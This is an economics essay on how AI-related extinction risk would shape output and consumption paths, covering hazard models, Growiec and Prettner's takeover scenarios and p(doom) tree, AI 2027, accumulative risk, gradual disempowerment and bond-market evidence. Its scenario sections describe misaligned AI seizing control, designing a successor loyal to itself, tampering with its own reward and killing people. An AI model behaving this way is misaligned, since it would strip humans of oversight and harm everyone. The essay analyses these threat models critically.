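In every history in this table, output grows by the same proportion each year until extinction, when it drops to zero. The last column nevertheless looks like an economy that booms for 20 years, stagnates and then declines. It falls because, after year 20, growth in the surviving histories no longer makes up for the output lost as more histories drop to zero.

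The median path, unlike the mean, does not decline gradually. It follows the surviving history up to 5.3 times the starting level, then drops vertically to zero at about year 17, by which time half the histories have ended.

An expected path can keep rising even when the risk of extinction is high. In the logarithmic form, the path peaks in year 1/ε, whatever the growth rate. If ε is 0.01 instead of 0.05, it peaks in year 100, at 148 times the starting level, although humanity has survived in fewer than 1% of histories by then. On average, extinction comes about 60 years before the peak.

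### Why faster growth shortens the expected lifespan

The expected lifespan is the average time until extinction. It equals the area under the survival curve, because each year adds to the average in proportion to the chance of still being alive in it. With m = ε·g·t, the cumulative hazard is ε·g·t²/2, so

M(t) = exp(−ε·g·t²/2)

This is half of a bell curve, and its area is known:

ET = ∫₀^∞ exp(−ε·g·t²/2) dt = √(π/(2εg))

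With ε = 0.05 and g = 10%, this gives 17.7 years. Growth is in the denominator, under a square root, so an economy that grows four times as fast lasts half as long. The hazard depends on how rich people are, so a faster-growing economy reaches dangerous levels of consumption sooner, and in this model faster growth doesn't make those levels safer.

The formula assumes that people start at the survival minimum, where the logarithmic hazard is zero. Growiec and Prettner also give a longer version for a richer starting point. If consumption began at ten times the minimum, the hazard with ε = 0.05 would start at 11.5%, and the expected lifespan would fall from about 18 years to 7. It is hard to see why the initial danger from AI should depend on how far people already are above subsistence, so the exact numbers are less credible than the direction of the effect. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep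 Dive 2*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint about an older formula, in which the hazard rises with consumption and falls with the production of safety. It calls the formula a vast simplification that might turn out to be roughly right.

Although faster growth shortens the lifespan, it also reduces the risk accumulated on the way to a given level of consumption, because the economy spends less time at each lower level. With ε = 0.05, the two effects compare as follows.

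| Growth rate | Expected lifespan | Chance of surviving until consumption is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 35 years | 0.5% |
| 10% | 18 years | 27% |
| 40% | 9 years | 72% |

Faster growth makes extinction come sooner, but it also makes people more likely to get rich first. Which matters more is a question of values, so it can't be answered from the hazard rate.

A similar trade-off can favour growth even for someone who cares only about survival, provided that rich societies eventually spend heavily on safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains the argument, which comes from Aschenbrenner: faster growth raises the risk in each year, but people may face fewer dangerous years because they become rich enough to prioritise safety sooner. Growiec and Prettner's model of runaway AI has no such shift to safety. Extinction is certain in their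 model, so growth can only change when it happens.

### A hazard that safety spending lowers

In the first draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner (2019) found that under moderate assumptions the yearly risk of extinction follows an inverted U, rising while a society is poor and falling once it is rich. He suggested that people today may live in a "time of perils", when technology is advanced enough to destroy them but they are not yet rich enough to choose to spend much on safety.

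The 2024 version with Trammell has a simpler model. Technology, A, sets the most that people could consume, and grows at a constant rate g. A planner decides what share x of this to consume and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard is

m = k · A^α · x^β

where k is a constant. The exponents have nothing to do with the ones in the production functions above. Because α is positive, better technology raises the risk if policy stays the same. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that β is larger than α, so that a society could lower the risk by holding its consumption steady and putting all further gains into safety. If β were smaller, the only way to survive would be to let consumption fall towards zero, which they regard as the end of civilisation by other means. Finally, β is larger than 1, so each further sacrifice buys less safety than the one before.

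At first the planner may sacrifice nothing. This is the best choice as long as

A^(−(α+θ−1)) ≥ k · β · v

where v is the value of humanity's future at that date, and θ is risk aversion, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The left side reflects what a little more consumption is worth, and the right side what a little more safety is worth. While this holds, x is 1 and the hazard grows at α·g a year. But technology keeps improving, so the left side shrinks, and v rises because a richer civilisation has more to lose. The two sides become equal at one date only, and from then on the planner gives up a growing share of consumption.

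Whether the hazard then falls fast enough depends on θ. If θ is greater than 1, welfare has an upper limit however rich people become. Further consumption is eventually worth very little compared with survival, and the hazard in the long run changes at the yearly rate

−g · (β−α)(θ−1) / (β+θ−1)

which is negative. The total area under the hazard curve is then finite, and humanity has a chance of surviving for ever. If θ is exactly 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow, and extinction is certain. If θ is less than 1, the hazard settles at a positive constant. For risk to rise, fall and leave a chance of permanent survival, therefore, society has to start out poor enough to accept the danger, and θ has to exceed 1.

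In their simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set θ at 1.5, technological growth at 2% a year, α at 1 and β at 2. They start it in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and choose the constant k so that the hazard today is about 0.1% a year. The hazard rises for roughly another 25 years, peaks below 0.2% and then declines. In the long run it falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%.

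Even a 35% chance of extinction barely changes the expected path, which never turns down because the yearly hazard stays well below the growth rate. But within each surviving history, consumption eventually grows at about 0.8% a year instead of 2%, because society gives up the rest for safety. GDP growth may also slow, depending on how society makes this sacrifice. Spending on services such as pandemic detection still counts as output, but banning a dangerous production process eliminates its output.

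In Gan's model of a leading AI company, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later system, so safety need not require a sacrifice every year. His numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose worked example has a 75% chance of catastrophe during 18 months of AI development at full speed. These numbers are judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. In one of his calculations, the risk could fall to 8% if the company put all its computing power into safety first, then resumed development and kept its spare computing power on safety. That calculation assumes research is only about 70% as productive as in his main scenario.

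The 75% case is one of the few in which average output would fall steeply within a short time. If the loss of control ended all production for people, output in the remaining quarter of histories would have to quadruple in 18 months to keep the average from falling. At growth of 30% a year, it would rise by less than half, and the average would fall to about 37% of its starting level.

Gan, as well as Trammell and Aschenbrenner, also distinguishes danger that builds up with time spent at a given level of technology from danger that comes with each advance. The effect of a slowdown depends on which kind of danger people face. If all the danger comes from advances, and each proportional advance carries the same risk at any speed, slower growth only postpones the risk. The expected path then falls only if each doubling of technology is more likely than not to kill everyone. If the danger builds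 up with time, a slowdown keeps people at each risky level for longer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that a ten-year leap in technology today would raise the chance of permanent survival in their simulation by about 0.7 percentage points.

This gain is small, and it relies on a planner who responds optimally to risk. They acknowledge that actual policy may be far from this. They also show that if θ is below 1, a rapid advance can shorten humanity's expected lifespan, as in Growiec and Prettner's formula. In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high, though growth above that rate adds to the risk.

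### Certain extinction on an uncertain date

Under all the smooth hazards above, humanity survives in some histories at every date, so the average can approach zero but never reaches it. The average reaches zero only if extinction is certain by a particular year.

Growiec and Prettner include cases in which everyone dies on a fixed date, for example when the AI acquires a technology that lets it do without something people need. Because the date is known, the expected path is the same as the single history, and both end in a vertical drop. Now suppose that extinction is certain but equally likely to come at any time between the start of 2030 and the start of 2040, and that output grows at 10% a year until extinction.

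| Start of year | Chance of being alive | Output in a surviving history (2030 = 100) | Average over all histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 2032 | 80% | 122 | 98 |
| 2034 | 60% | 149 | 90 |
| 2036 | 40% | 182 | 73 |
| 2038 | 20% | 223 | 45 |
| 2040 | 0% | none | 0 |

The average path falls slowly at first, then steeply, and reaches zero in 2040. Each history in the average rises until extinction, when it drops to zero. The hazard rate is 1/(2040 − t), which starts at 10% a year and grows without limit as 2040 approaches, because the remaining histories must all end in less and less time.

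Slower growth makes the decline start sooner and look straighter. At the 1.9% trend, the average falls to 55 by 2035. At 20% growth, it would rise to 136 in 2035 and then collapse. The slope therefore depends on two assumptions, the growth rate before extinction and the range of possible extinction dates, and readers cannot separate their effects from the line alone.

### What averaging can explain about a drawn extinction line

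Richey's description of the purple line on the Dallas chart fits a single history better than an average, and Wynne and Derr give no sign that they averaged anything. If the line slopes before it reaches zero, though, the reason could be uncertainty about the date of extinction. The line would then be an average over histories that all end in extinction, as in the last table.

An average over all possible futures is a much less likely explanation. Suppose output per person grows at 1.9% a year from 2026 in the futures where people survive. By 2050 it is 57% higher, so the average would be below its 2026 level only if the probability of extinction by then exceeded 36%. With a probability of 5%, a figure from the survey of AI researchers mentioned earlier, the average would grow at about 1.7% a year instead of 1.9%, and on most charts the two lines would be hard to tell apart. Wynne and Derr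 put little weight on extinction, so an average reflecting their view would lie close to the trend.

An averaged path also cannot show that anyone would become poorer before extinction. If a downward slope on a chart represents a real fall in output, people would notice shortages or falling incomes and might have time to react. If it represents uncertainty about the date of extinction, people would see no such warning in the figures. In every history in the last table, output grows by 10% a year until the day of extinction.

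## Sudden and gradual routes to catastrophe once AI runs the economy

A hazard rate gives the chance of extinction but doesn't specify what would kill people or whether the machines would keep running afterwards. Answering those questions requires a model of who controls production and what they use it for. Growiec and Prettner provide such a model for transformative AI in the April 2026 version of their paper. Other accounts describe a slower loss of control, or follow a takeover year by year.

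### When machines do the thinking

Growiec and Prettner divide the inputs to production into hardware, which does physical work, and software, which provides the instructions. Their software includes human thinking as well as computer programs. They leave out human muscle power. Measuring capital in units of the physical work it does gives a slightly simplified version of their production function:

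Y = F(K, S), where S = A · (h·N + ψ·χ·K)

S is software, A is technology, N is population and h is the average person's skill. χ is the share of capital that consists of computers, and ψ is the efficiency of their algorithms. The plus sign represents the crucial assumption that computers can replace people in every kind of thinking. Growth can take off even if computers and people are imperfect substitutes, but they must replace each other more easily than capital and labour do in the production function used earlier.

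Doubling both hardware and software doubles output, so output also equals K · F(1, S/K). As machines multiply, the human part of S becomes negligible, and S/K approaches A·ψ·χ. Better technology keeps raising the amount of software per machine, but software is of little use without hardware to act on it. Extra software therefore adds less and less, and F approaches a ceiling, a_K. The result is

Y ≈ a_K · K

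and output grows at about the same rate as capital.

If some of the thinking still needs people, software (S) can't grow as fast as capital (K). Suppose that F is K·S/(K+S) and that people provide a fixed 100 units of software. Raising capital from 100 to 10,000 then raises output only from 50 to 99. If software is instead always ten times as large as capital, the same increase multiplies output by 100.

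In the economy that still needs human thinking, lasting growth must come from technology that makes people more productive. Growiec and Prettner set this growth rate at 1.75% a year, based on history. For the automated economy, they use the 20–30% annual growth rate of computing hardware. Over 25 years, the lower rate raises output by 54%, while the higher rates multiply output by about 95 to 700.

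The weakest part of this estimate is extending the growth rate of computing hardware to the whole economy. Hardware grew that fast inside an economy that grew by a few per cent a year, and it could draw on the rest of that economy for energy, factories and engineers, whereas a whole economy has no such outside supply. In the earlier example, where yearly output is worth half the capital stock and 5% of capital wears out each year, growth of 25% would require reinvesting 60% of output. Growiec and Prettner accept that growth depends on how much the AI saves, and they assume that energy and other necessities don't run short. They also repeat their calculations for growth rates from 5 to 40%.

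### Whether fast growth requires an AI takeover

Growiec and Prettner claim that growth can't explode while people remain in charge. Production depends on management, politics and military command, and if people keep these tasks, their slow decisions limit output, as in the example where it stalls at 99. Growiec and Prettner expect competition to remove this bottleneck, since a company or country that lets AI decide will outgrow one that doesn't. They also expect AI to stay in charge, because its abilities would keep growing much faster than people's.

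This argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. It gives a good reason to think that machines would have to make most decisions. But a takeover, in their sense, also means that people can no longer interfere, and fast growth doesn't obviously require that. Shareholders don't slow a company down by keeping the right to dismiss its managers. Human decisions limit output only if producing more requires more such decisions, and a yearly vote on the machines' goals would take no longer in an economy a hundred times the size. The voters might not understand what they were voting on, which is a serious reason to fear losing control. But this is a problem of supervision, and it doesn't make human control incompatible with growth.

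They cite an earlier result of Growiec's that also weakens the claim: fully automating either production or research is enough for growth to take off. Growth could then take off while people keep making the high-level decisions in production, unless those decisions also hold back research.

The comparison between the two futures also exaggerates how much a takeover would add to growth. Growiec and Prettner expect transformative AI to raise growth somewhat even if people stay in control, because it would be useful for so many tasks. Yet they use the historical growth rate of 1.75% when they calculate welfare without a takeover.

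### The tree behind p(doom)

"P(doom)" is a popular name for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Growiec and Prettner use it for either extinction or permanent disempowerment, and calculate it from a tree with four branching points:

- p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period.
- p₂ is the probability that it takes over, if it arrives.
- p₃ is the probability that its goals are misaligned with human flourishing, if it takes over.
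- p₄ is the probability that an AI with good goals at the start is not corrigible, meaning that it can't correct those goals when circumstances change or it learns that they were flawed.

A takeover can therefore end in doom because the AI has bad goals from the beginning or because initially good goals go wrong later:

p(doom) = p₁·p₂·p₃ + p₁·p₂·(1 − p₃)·p₄

One row of the table, "Aligned ASI Possible" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), sets the four probabilities at 0.7, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6. The chance of a takeover is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. Misalignment from the start contributes 0.63 × 0.4, or 25.2%, and later failure contributes 0.63 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 22.7%, for a total of about 48%. The other 52% consists of a 30% chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive, a 7% chance that it arrives without taking over, and a 15% chance of a takeover that goes well.

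The table puts this row next to AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 50%, but Growiec and Prettner chose the four component probabilities as illustrations and warn readers not to attribute them to the people named in the table. They know of no expert who has estimated the components.

The components still matter because the same p(doom) can go with very different economic prospects. If all four are 0.5, p(doom) is 19%, transformative AI has a 50% chance of never arriving, and the probability of a benign growth explosion is 6%. Another row, with values of 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, gives almost the same p(doom), but transformative AI is certain to arrive, people have a 70% chance of staying in control, and the probability of a benign growth explosion is 10.5%.

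### Five ways for an AI in charge to fail

After a takeover, the AI decides how to divide output between consumption and new machines. If its goals are aligned with people's, it chooses the path of human consumption that gives the greatest welfare over time. Growiec and Prettner describe five ways this can go wrong. They calculate the chance of survival in most cases but not the path of output, so the output column below is inferred from their equations.

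| What goes wrong | Total output | Human consumption | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Grows at 20–30% a year | Grows with output | Certain |
| The AI is indifferent to people | Keeps growing | Zero from the takeover | Ends at the takeover |
| Its goal omits something people need | Keeps growing | Zero once the AI stops providing it | Ends at the takeover or on a later date |
| Its goal includes something lethal | Keeps growing | Zero once the lethal thing spreads | Ends at the takeover or on a later date |
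| Growth has mounting side effects | Keeps growing, unless the final disaster destroys the machines too | Grows until extinction | Probability falls smoothly towards zero |
| The AI stops working | Grows, then collapses | Grows, then collapses | Uncertain |

The indifferent AI maximises something other than human consumption, such as the number of paperclips in a thought experiment. People get nothing and die at once, but the only change in the equations is that paperclips replace human consumption. If the AI values paperclips in the same way that an aligned AI would value human consumption, it saves and invests the same amounts, and total output follows the same path as in the benign future.

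An AI's goal might include providing people with food and entertainment but omit essentials such as fresh water, oxygen or a bearable temperature. Providing these essentials uses resources without advancing the goal, so the AI cuts them to the minimum. People may die long after the takeover if the AI must first invent a way to do without the missing item. For example, if factories and homes depend on the same water, the AI has to keep it flowing until it can build factories that don't need any. People grow richer until then. After the water is cut off, everyone dies and the AI continues producing the goods included in its goal.

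The opposite mistake is to include something deadly in the AI's goal. Growiec and Prettner give examples such as bacteria that help to produce energy but kill people, and an addictive drug that was unknown when the AI's values became fixed. If the deadly thing is also productive, as the bacteria are, output might grow faster shortly before the deaths.

In the scenario with mounting side effects, the AI does care about people but underestimates the danger that growth creates, so the hazard rises with consumption, as described earlier. Growiec and Prettner include three kinds of side effect: a greater risk of disasters such as nuclear war, the build-up of pollution, and psychological harm from losing purpose and social ties. One formula covers all three, although their effects on production would differ. A nuclear war would destroy machines as well as people, while pollution could kill people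 without harming machines. Despair would barely affect output in an economy where people no longer work.

The last failure is the only one in which total output must fall. People have come to rely on machines they can't operate or repair, and then the AI stops. It might, for example, have altered itself to receive its full reward without doing anything. After 25 years of 25% annual growth, output would be about 265 times its level at the takeover. If the survivors produced as much as the world did at the takeover, output would still have fallen by 99.6%. They would probably produce far less, since most of the old equipment would be gone. Growiec and Prettner think people might fall back to a primitive level of technology amid violent conflict, and leave open whether humanity would recover.

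### A boom that ends within hours

In Growiec and Prettner's model, an indifferent AI has no reason to keep people alive after the takeover. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it would have a reason while people can still resist, because keeping them content is safer. In the "race" ending, one of the scenario's two, a fictional American company keeps using an AI system despite signs that it is misaligned, and the system designs its successor to be loyal to it. By the end of 2027, GDP is "ballooning", and people have probably just lost their last chance to control their own future.

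The economic boom lasts until the AI kills most people. In 2028, growth is "stratospheric", and factories in special economic zones soon make a million robots a month. By 2029, most people live on a luxurious basic income, poverty has ended, and most diseases have a cure. Early in 2030, the robot economy begins to run out of space, and for about three months it spreads around the areas where people live. In the middle of the year, the AI triggers biological weapons that have already infected almost everyone, and most people die within hours. The machines then expand across the solar system. Total output never falls, and human consumption is probably near its peak just before it drops to zero.

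Growth in this scenario is several times faster than Growiec and Prettner assume. It accelerates about thirtyfold (1.5 orders of magnitude), so an economy that used to double every 20 years would grow by about 110% a year. One argument for such speed is that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, so an economy of robots might copy itself about as quickly. The comparison is optimistic, because a car factory can't build another car factory and depends on mines, steelworks and chip plants that took decades to build. The scenario also assumes that superintelligent AI designs everything and that raw materials don't run out, at least for a while.

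*AI 2027* is also relevant to the claim that fast growth requires a takeover. In mid-2028 the AI still needs permission for high-level decisions, but officials almost always grant it, so formal human approval doesn't slow the economy. It doesn't protect anyone either, because the officials no longer exercise independent judgement. The scenario is fiction and can't settle the question, but it shows how people could lose control while officials still sign the orders.

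The dates are tentative. In a note added in November 2025, the team said that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. They also compare predicting the later events to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The scenario is more useful for its order of events, in which people first lose control of AI, then grow richer for two and a half years, and then die.

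### Disruptions that add up to a collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, such as a single AI killing everyone on purpose. In accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The AI systems behind these disruptions don't have to be superintelligent or share a goal.

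Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc with separate technologies and financial systems. Fake videos and propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, riots break out, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Together, these problems overwhelm countries that might have coped with any one of them.

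Kasirzadeh gives no figures for output before the attack, so its path is unclear. The lost jobs wouldn't necessarily reduce output, since machines have taken over the work. But the end of much world trade and repeated market crashes probably would, so the economy could stagnate or shrink for years before it collapses. Her diagram shows accumulative risk climbing in a zigzag, with partial recoveries, on a time axis without units. Because it plots the escalation of danger, inverting it wouldn't give a path for GDP.

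Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. The permanence of the collapse is the least supported part of her argument. She answers another objection, that so many interacting causes are impossible to track, by saying that realism requires complexity, and she calls for simulations to test the idea. Until someone runs them, her scenario shows that such a collapse is conceivable but gives little idea of how likely it is.

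Growiec and Prettner equate accumulative risk with their mounting side effects, and decisive risk with an AI that is indifferent or has a badly specified goal. The two accounts of gradual danger match only partly. In both, a final shock becomes more likely to be fatal as time passes, but Growiec and Prettner describe one AI controlling a booming economy, while Kasirzadeh describes many AI systems disrupting an economy that people still run. Growiec and Prettner's tree includes AI-related existential risk only if transformative AI arrives and takes over, so their p(doom) would leave out Kasirzadeh's scenario.

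### Losing out while the economy grows

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a route to catastrophe that requires neither a hostile AI nor a collapse. They argue that the economy serves people fairly well today largely because it depends on them. About 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so companies have to attract people both as workers and as customers. If AI does the work, most income no longer goes to workers, and companies have less and less reason to make what people want. Companies that insist on close human oversight also lose business to competitors that don't.

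Wages might give no early warning. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. The bottleneck described above helps explain this. While some essential tasks still need people, adding machines makes their work more valuable. Once too few such tasks remain, workers compete directly with machines, and their pay falls towards the cost of running a machine.

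Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay as rich as they are now or get richer, through shares, redistribution or a basic income, but control a shrinking part of the economy. GDP grows quickly and the economy looks prosperous. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is wealthy by standard measures. AI outbids them for land, energy and raw materials, and supply chains for human necessities collapse because they are no longer profitable. Entertainment might still be cheap and plentiful. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction.

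Which of the two happens depends on how fast people's share falls compared with how fast output grows. If output grows at 20% a year for 20 years, it becomes 38 times as large, so people's share could fall from 70% to 2% and they would still consume slightly more than before. Growth doesn't make up for a smaller share of anything in fixed supply. If people's share of the world's farmland fell from 70% to 2%, they would need 35 times as much food from each hectare to eat as well as before. The case for absolute disempowerment is therefore much stronger for land and energy than for manufactured goods.

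But people own the land, so if AI companies bid up its price, landowners get richer, and governments can tax the gains and share them out. Kulveit and colleagues answer that governments have treated citizens well partly because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies would need citizens much less, and those who depended on its payments would have little bargaining power. They compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is better evidence that citizens would lose political influence than that they would become poor, since some oil states share their revenue generously. Absolute disempowerment therefore requires property rights or redistribution to fail, as well as people losing their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why this could happen but don't estimate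 how likely it is.

They warn that apparent prosperity could hide the shift in economic power, so people might not notice it or join forces to stop it. Resistance would also be difficult because companies that profit from replacing workers would use their wealth to influence politics and culture, and each country would fear falling behind the others. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques gradual scenarios, including this one and Kasirzadeh's. It argues that they all assume, openly or not, that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. One reason to doubt this assumption is that companies that build AI currently depend on an economy in which most spending comes from households, so a large loss of wages could cut off their revenue before machines could sustain an economy of their own. If progress stopped halfway for this or any other reason,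 people would still have essential work to do, and wages might still be on the rising part of their path.

### Where the accounts put the decline

None of these accounts forecasts a slow fall in total output. In *AI 2027*, the economy booms through the extinction, and Growiec and Prettner's equations imply the same for most of the failures they consider. Output also keeps growing in Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Output collapses suddenly if the AI stops working, or after the cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Only Kasirzadeh leaves room for years of economic weakness before the catastrophe, and she doesn't say that output would fall in those years.

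A slow fall in human consumption is easier to find. Absolute disempowerment would cause one, though rising output would conceal it in the GDP figures. If the extinction line on the Dallas chart shows what people consume and slopes down before it reaches zero, absolute disempowerment is the best match among these accounts. The warning signs would be rising prices for food, land and energy relative to people's incomes. In *AI 2027* and most of Growiec and Prettner's failure scenarios, there would be no economic warning, because people's living standards either rise until the end or drop to zero at the takeover.

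## Why output might fall before the final loss

The hazard models above hold growth fixed however great the danger, so they show a gradual decline only in the average over many futures. But people who expected a catastrophe might save less, put off repairs or stop going to work. Output would then fall within a single future, before anyone had died.

### Saving for a future that may not come

Models of saving give less weight to welfare the further away it is. At a discount rate ρ, welfare at date t has a weight of e^(−ρt). If people also face a constant hazard m, the chance that anyone is alive to enjoy that welfare is e^(−mt). Writing u(c) for the welfare that people get from consumption c, expected welfare is

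∫ e^(−ρt) · e^(−mt) · u(c) dt = ∫ e^(−(ρ+m)t) · u(c) dt

The hazard therefore acts like a higher discount rate. If saving doesn't alter the risk, someone who discounts at 3% and faces a 2% yearly risk of extinction saves as much as someone who discounts at 5% and faces no such risk.

Less saving means fewer machines and buildings. In the long run, people keep adding capital until the last unit earns just enough to make up for wear, impatience and danger. With the production function used earlier, an extra unit of capital yields α·Y/K a year, so the capital stock settles where

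α · Y/K = ρ + m + w

Here w is the share of capital that wears out each year. When α is one third and the economy has no trend growth, output is proportional to 1/√(ρ + m + w). If ρ is 3% and w is 5%, then ρ + m + w is 8% without a hazard and 10% with a hazard m of 2%. The hazard therefore lowers output to √(8/10), or about 89%, of what it would be without the hazard.

| Hazard per year | Long-run change in capital | Long-run change in output | Average time until extinction |
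|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −16% | −6% | 100 years |
| 2% | −28% | −11% | 50 years |
| 5% | −52% | −22% | 20 years |
| 10% | −70% | −33% | 10 years |

These falls are slow because capital wears out slowly. At a hazard of 2%, half the fall in output takes about 7 years if risk aversion, θ, is 1, and about 11 years if θ is 2. The fall is slower at a higher θ because people dislike uneven consumption more, so they run capital down more gradually. Nine tenths of the fall takes 22 to 34 years.

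At a hazard of 10%, people would like to consume more than the economy produces, but they can't consume existing capital, so the most they can do is stop investing. Capital then shrinks by 5% a year and output by 1.7%, so output takes 11 years to complete half its fall and 22 to 26 years to complete nine tenths. Most histories end long before that. Half of all histories end within seven years, when output is down by only 11%.

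Consumption rises at first, even as output falls. When a hazard of 2% appears, people cut investment from 21% of output to between 8 and 12%, and their consumption jumps by 11 to 16%. Measured living standards would therefore improve in the first years of danger. Later, as the capital stock shrinks, consumption falls to about 6% below its old level.

With trend growth of 2% a year, output might not decline at all. A hazard of 2% would lower growth to about 1% in the first year. Growth would then recover over the next two decades, leaving output about 9% below its old path. Even if all investment stopped, better technology would add 1.3 percentage points to growth and capital wearing out would subtract 1.7, so output would fall by only about 0.3% a year, which would look like stagnation on most charts.

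All these figures assume that everyone believes in the danger. If only a minority did, they could sell their shares and bonds to people who were less worried, and the buyers would maintain much of the capital stock. After an AI takeover, human fears might not affect investment at all, because the AI would decide how much to invest.

### When everyone knows the date

Some investment remains worthwhile under a constant hazard because there is always some chance of a long future, but a known end date removes that chance. Suppose a machine costs $100, earns $8 in its first year and loses 5% of its capacity each year. It takes almost 20 years to earn back its price, so nobody would buy one 15 years before the end date.

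As machines become scarcer, the remaining ones earn more, which keeps some investment going for longer. With the same numbers as before and decades of notice, people gradually cut investment and stop altogether 10 to 12 years before the end. By then output is 10 to 12% below normal, and by the final day 26% below.

If people learn the date only ten years ahead, they stop investing at once. Output falls by 15% over the ten years, but consumption jumps by 26% on the first day, because people now consume everything they produce. On the last day, consumption is still 7% higher than before the announcement.

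Output could fall more steeply if people can consume capital directly, for example by slaughtering breeding animals or burning fuel reserves. In a textbook model where people can turn any machine back into consumer goods, capital and output both fall gradually, reaching zero on the final day. This would match a line that slopes down and then ends at zero, but most modern capital plainly can't be turned back into consumer goods.

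The model also assumes that people keep working. If a third of workers quit, output would immediately fall by 24%, nearly as much as it would from decades of falling investment. But people with ten years left would still need food and electricity, so mass quitting seems more likely in the last weeks or months than years earlier.

### What interest rates reveal about expectations

If people expect extinction and save less, borrowers have to offer more to attract the remaining savings. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this to test whether investors expect transformative AI. In the simplest version of their theory, the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, is

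r = ρ + m + θ·g

where g is the growth rate of consumption. Rapid growth raises the rate because people who expect to be much richer have little reason to save. With θ at 1, a discount rate of 1% and no hazard, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%. A 10% hazard would add ten points, exactly as ten extra points of growth would. Interest rates can therefore show that investors expect something drastic, but not whether they expect abundance or extinction.

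Chow and colleagues test the growth part of the formula by comparing changes in ten-year real interest rates with changes in expected growth. They use two datasets. One consists of inflation-linked bonds, whose yields measure real rates directly, and the other combines ordinary bonds with professional inflation forecasts for 89 countries. The relationship is positive in every specification. On average, a rise of one percentage point in expected growth is associated with a rise of about half a point in the real rate. But growth expectations explain no more than a tenth of the movement in rates, and a causal test using news about patents was still in progress in this draft.

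Evidence on extinction has to be indirect, and it comes from studies of individual risk. When a new AIDS therapy in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies suggest that people invest less when they expect a shorter life. They could understate the effect of extinction, which would also kill the children for whom many people save. But a diagnosis is far more certain than a forecast about AI, and people may not act on the forecast.

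The draft also cites Cold War surveys, but they are of little help. The theory predicts a negative correlation between fear of nuclear war and saving, while the draft describes the correlation as positive in American data and negative across 19 rich countries.

Several objections concern the link between growth and interest rates. Chow and colleagues note that uncertainty makes people save as a precaution, which lowers rates. They also accept that growth might not raise rates if people care mainly about their position relative to others, or if new products keep extra spending just as valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not a single thing.

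Caleb Maresca of New York University makes the objection precise with a model of unequal households. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes his result that the risk-free rate can fall to near zero even while growth rises from 2% to 11%. If this is right, low rates are weak evidence against a coming boom. They are still better evidence against a widespread fear of extinction, because a higher risk of death raises interest rates in all the models that Chow and colleagues review.

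A later test, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), examined US government bond yields around 30 major model releases by leading AI companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks, whereas they should have risen if the releases had made investors expect either faster growth or extinction. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The changes around the other 13 were statistically insignificant.

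This result is fairly robust for the 15 trading days on either side of a release. For 30 days on either side, the pooled result is no longer significant once Andrews and Farboodi correct for testing many kinds of bond.

Its meaning is less clear. In their simplest model, an average release lowers either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. If the second reading is right, 30 releases would lower that probability by about 3 percentage points. Unless news on other days raised it again, investors must have put it at 3% or more at the start, which seems far too high.

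Andrews and Farboodi also compare ordinary government bonds with inflation-linked ones. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability should not change the ratio of their prices. The ratio did change for longer maturities, so changing fears of extinction can't be the whole explanation. Other possibilities are that AI enriches wealthy people who save a lot, or that it makes government debt safer by improving the government's finances.

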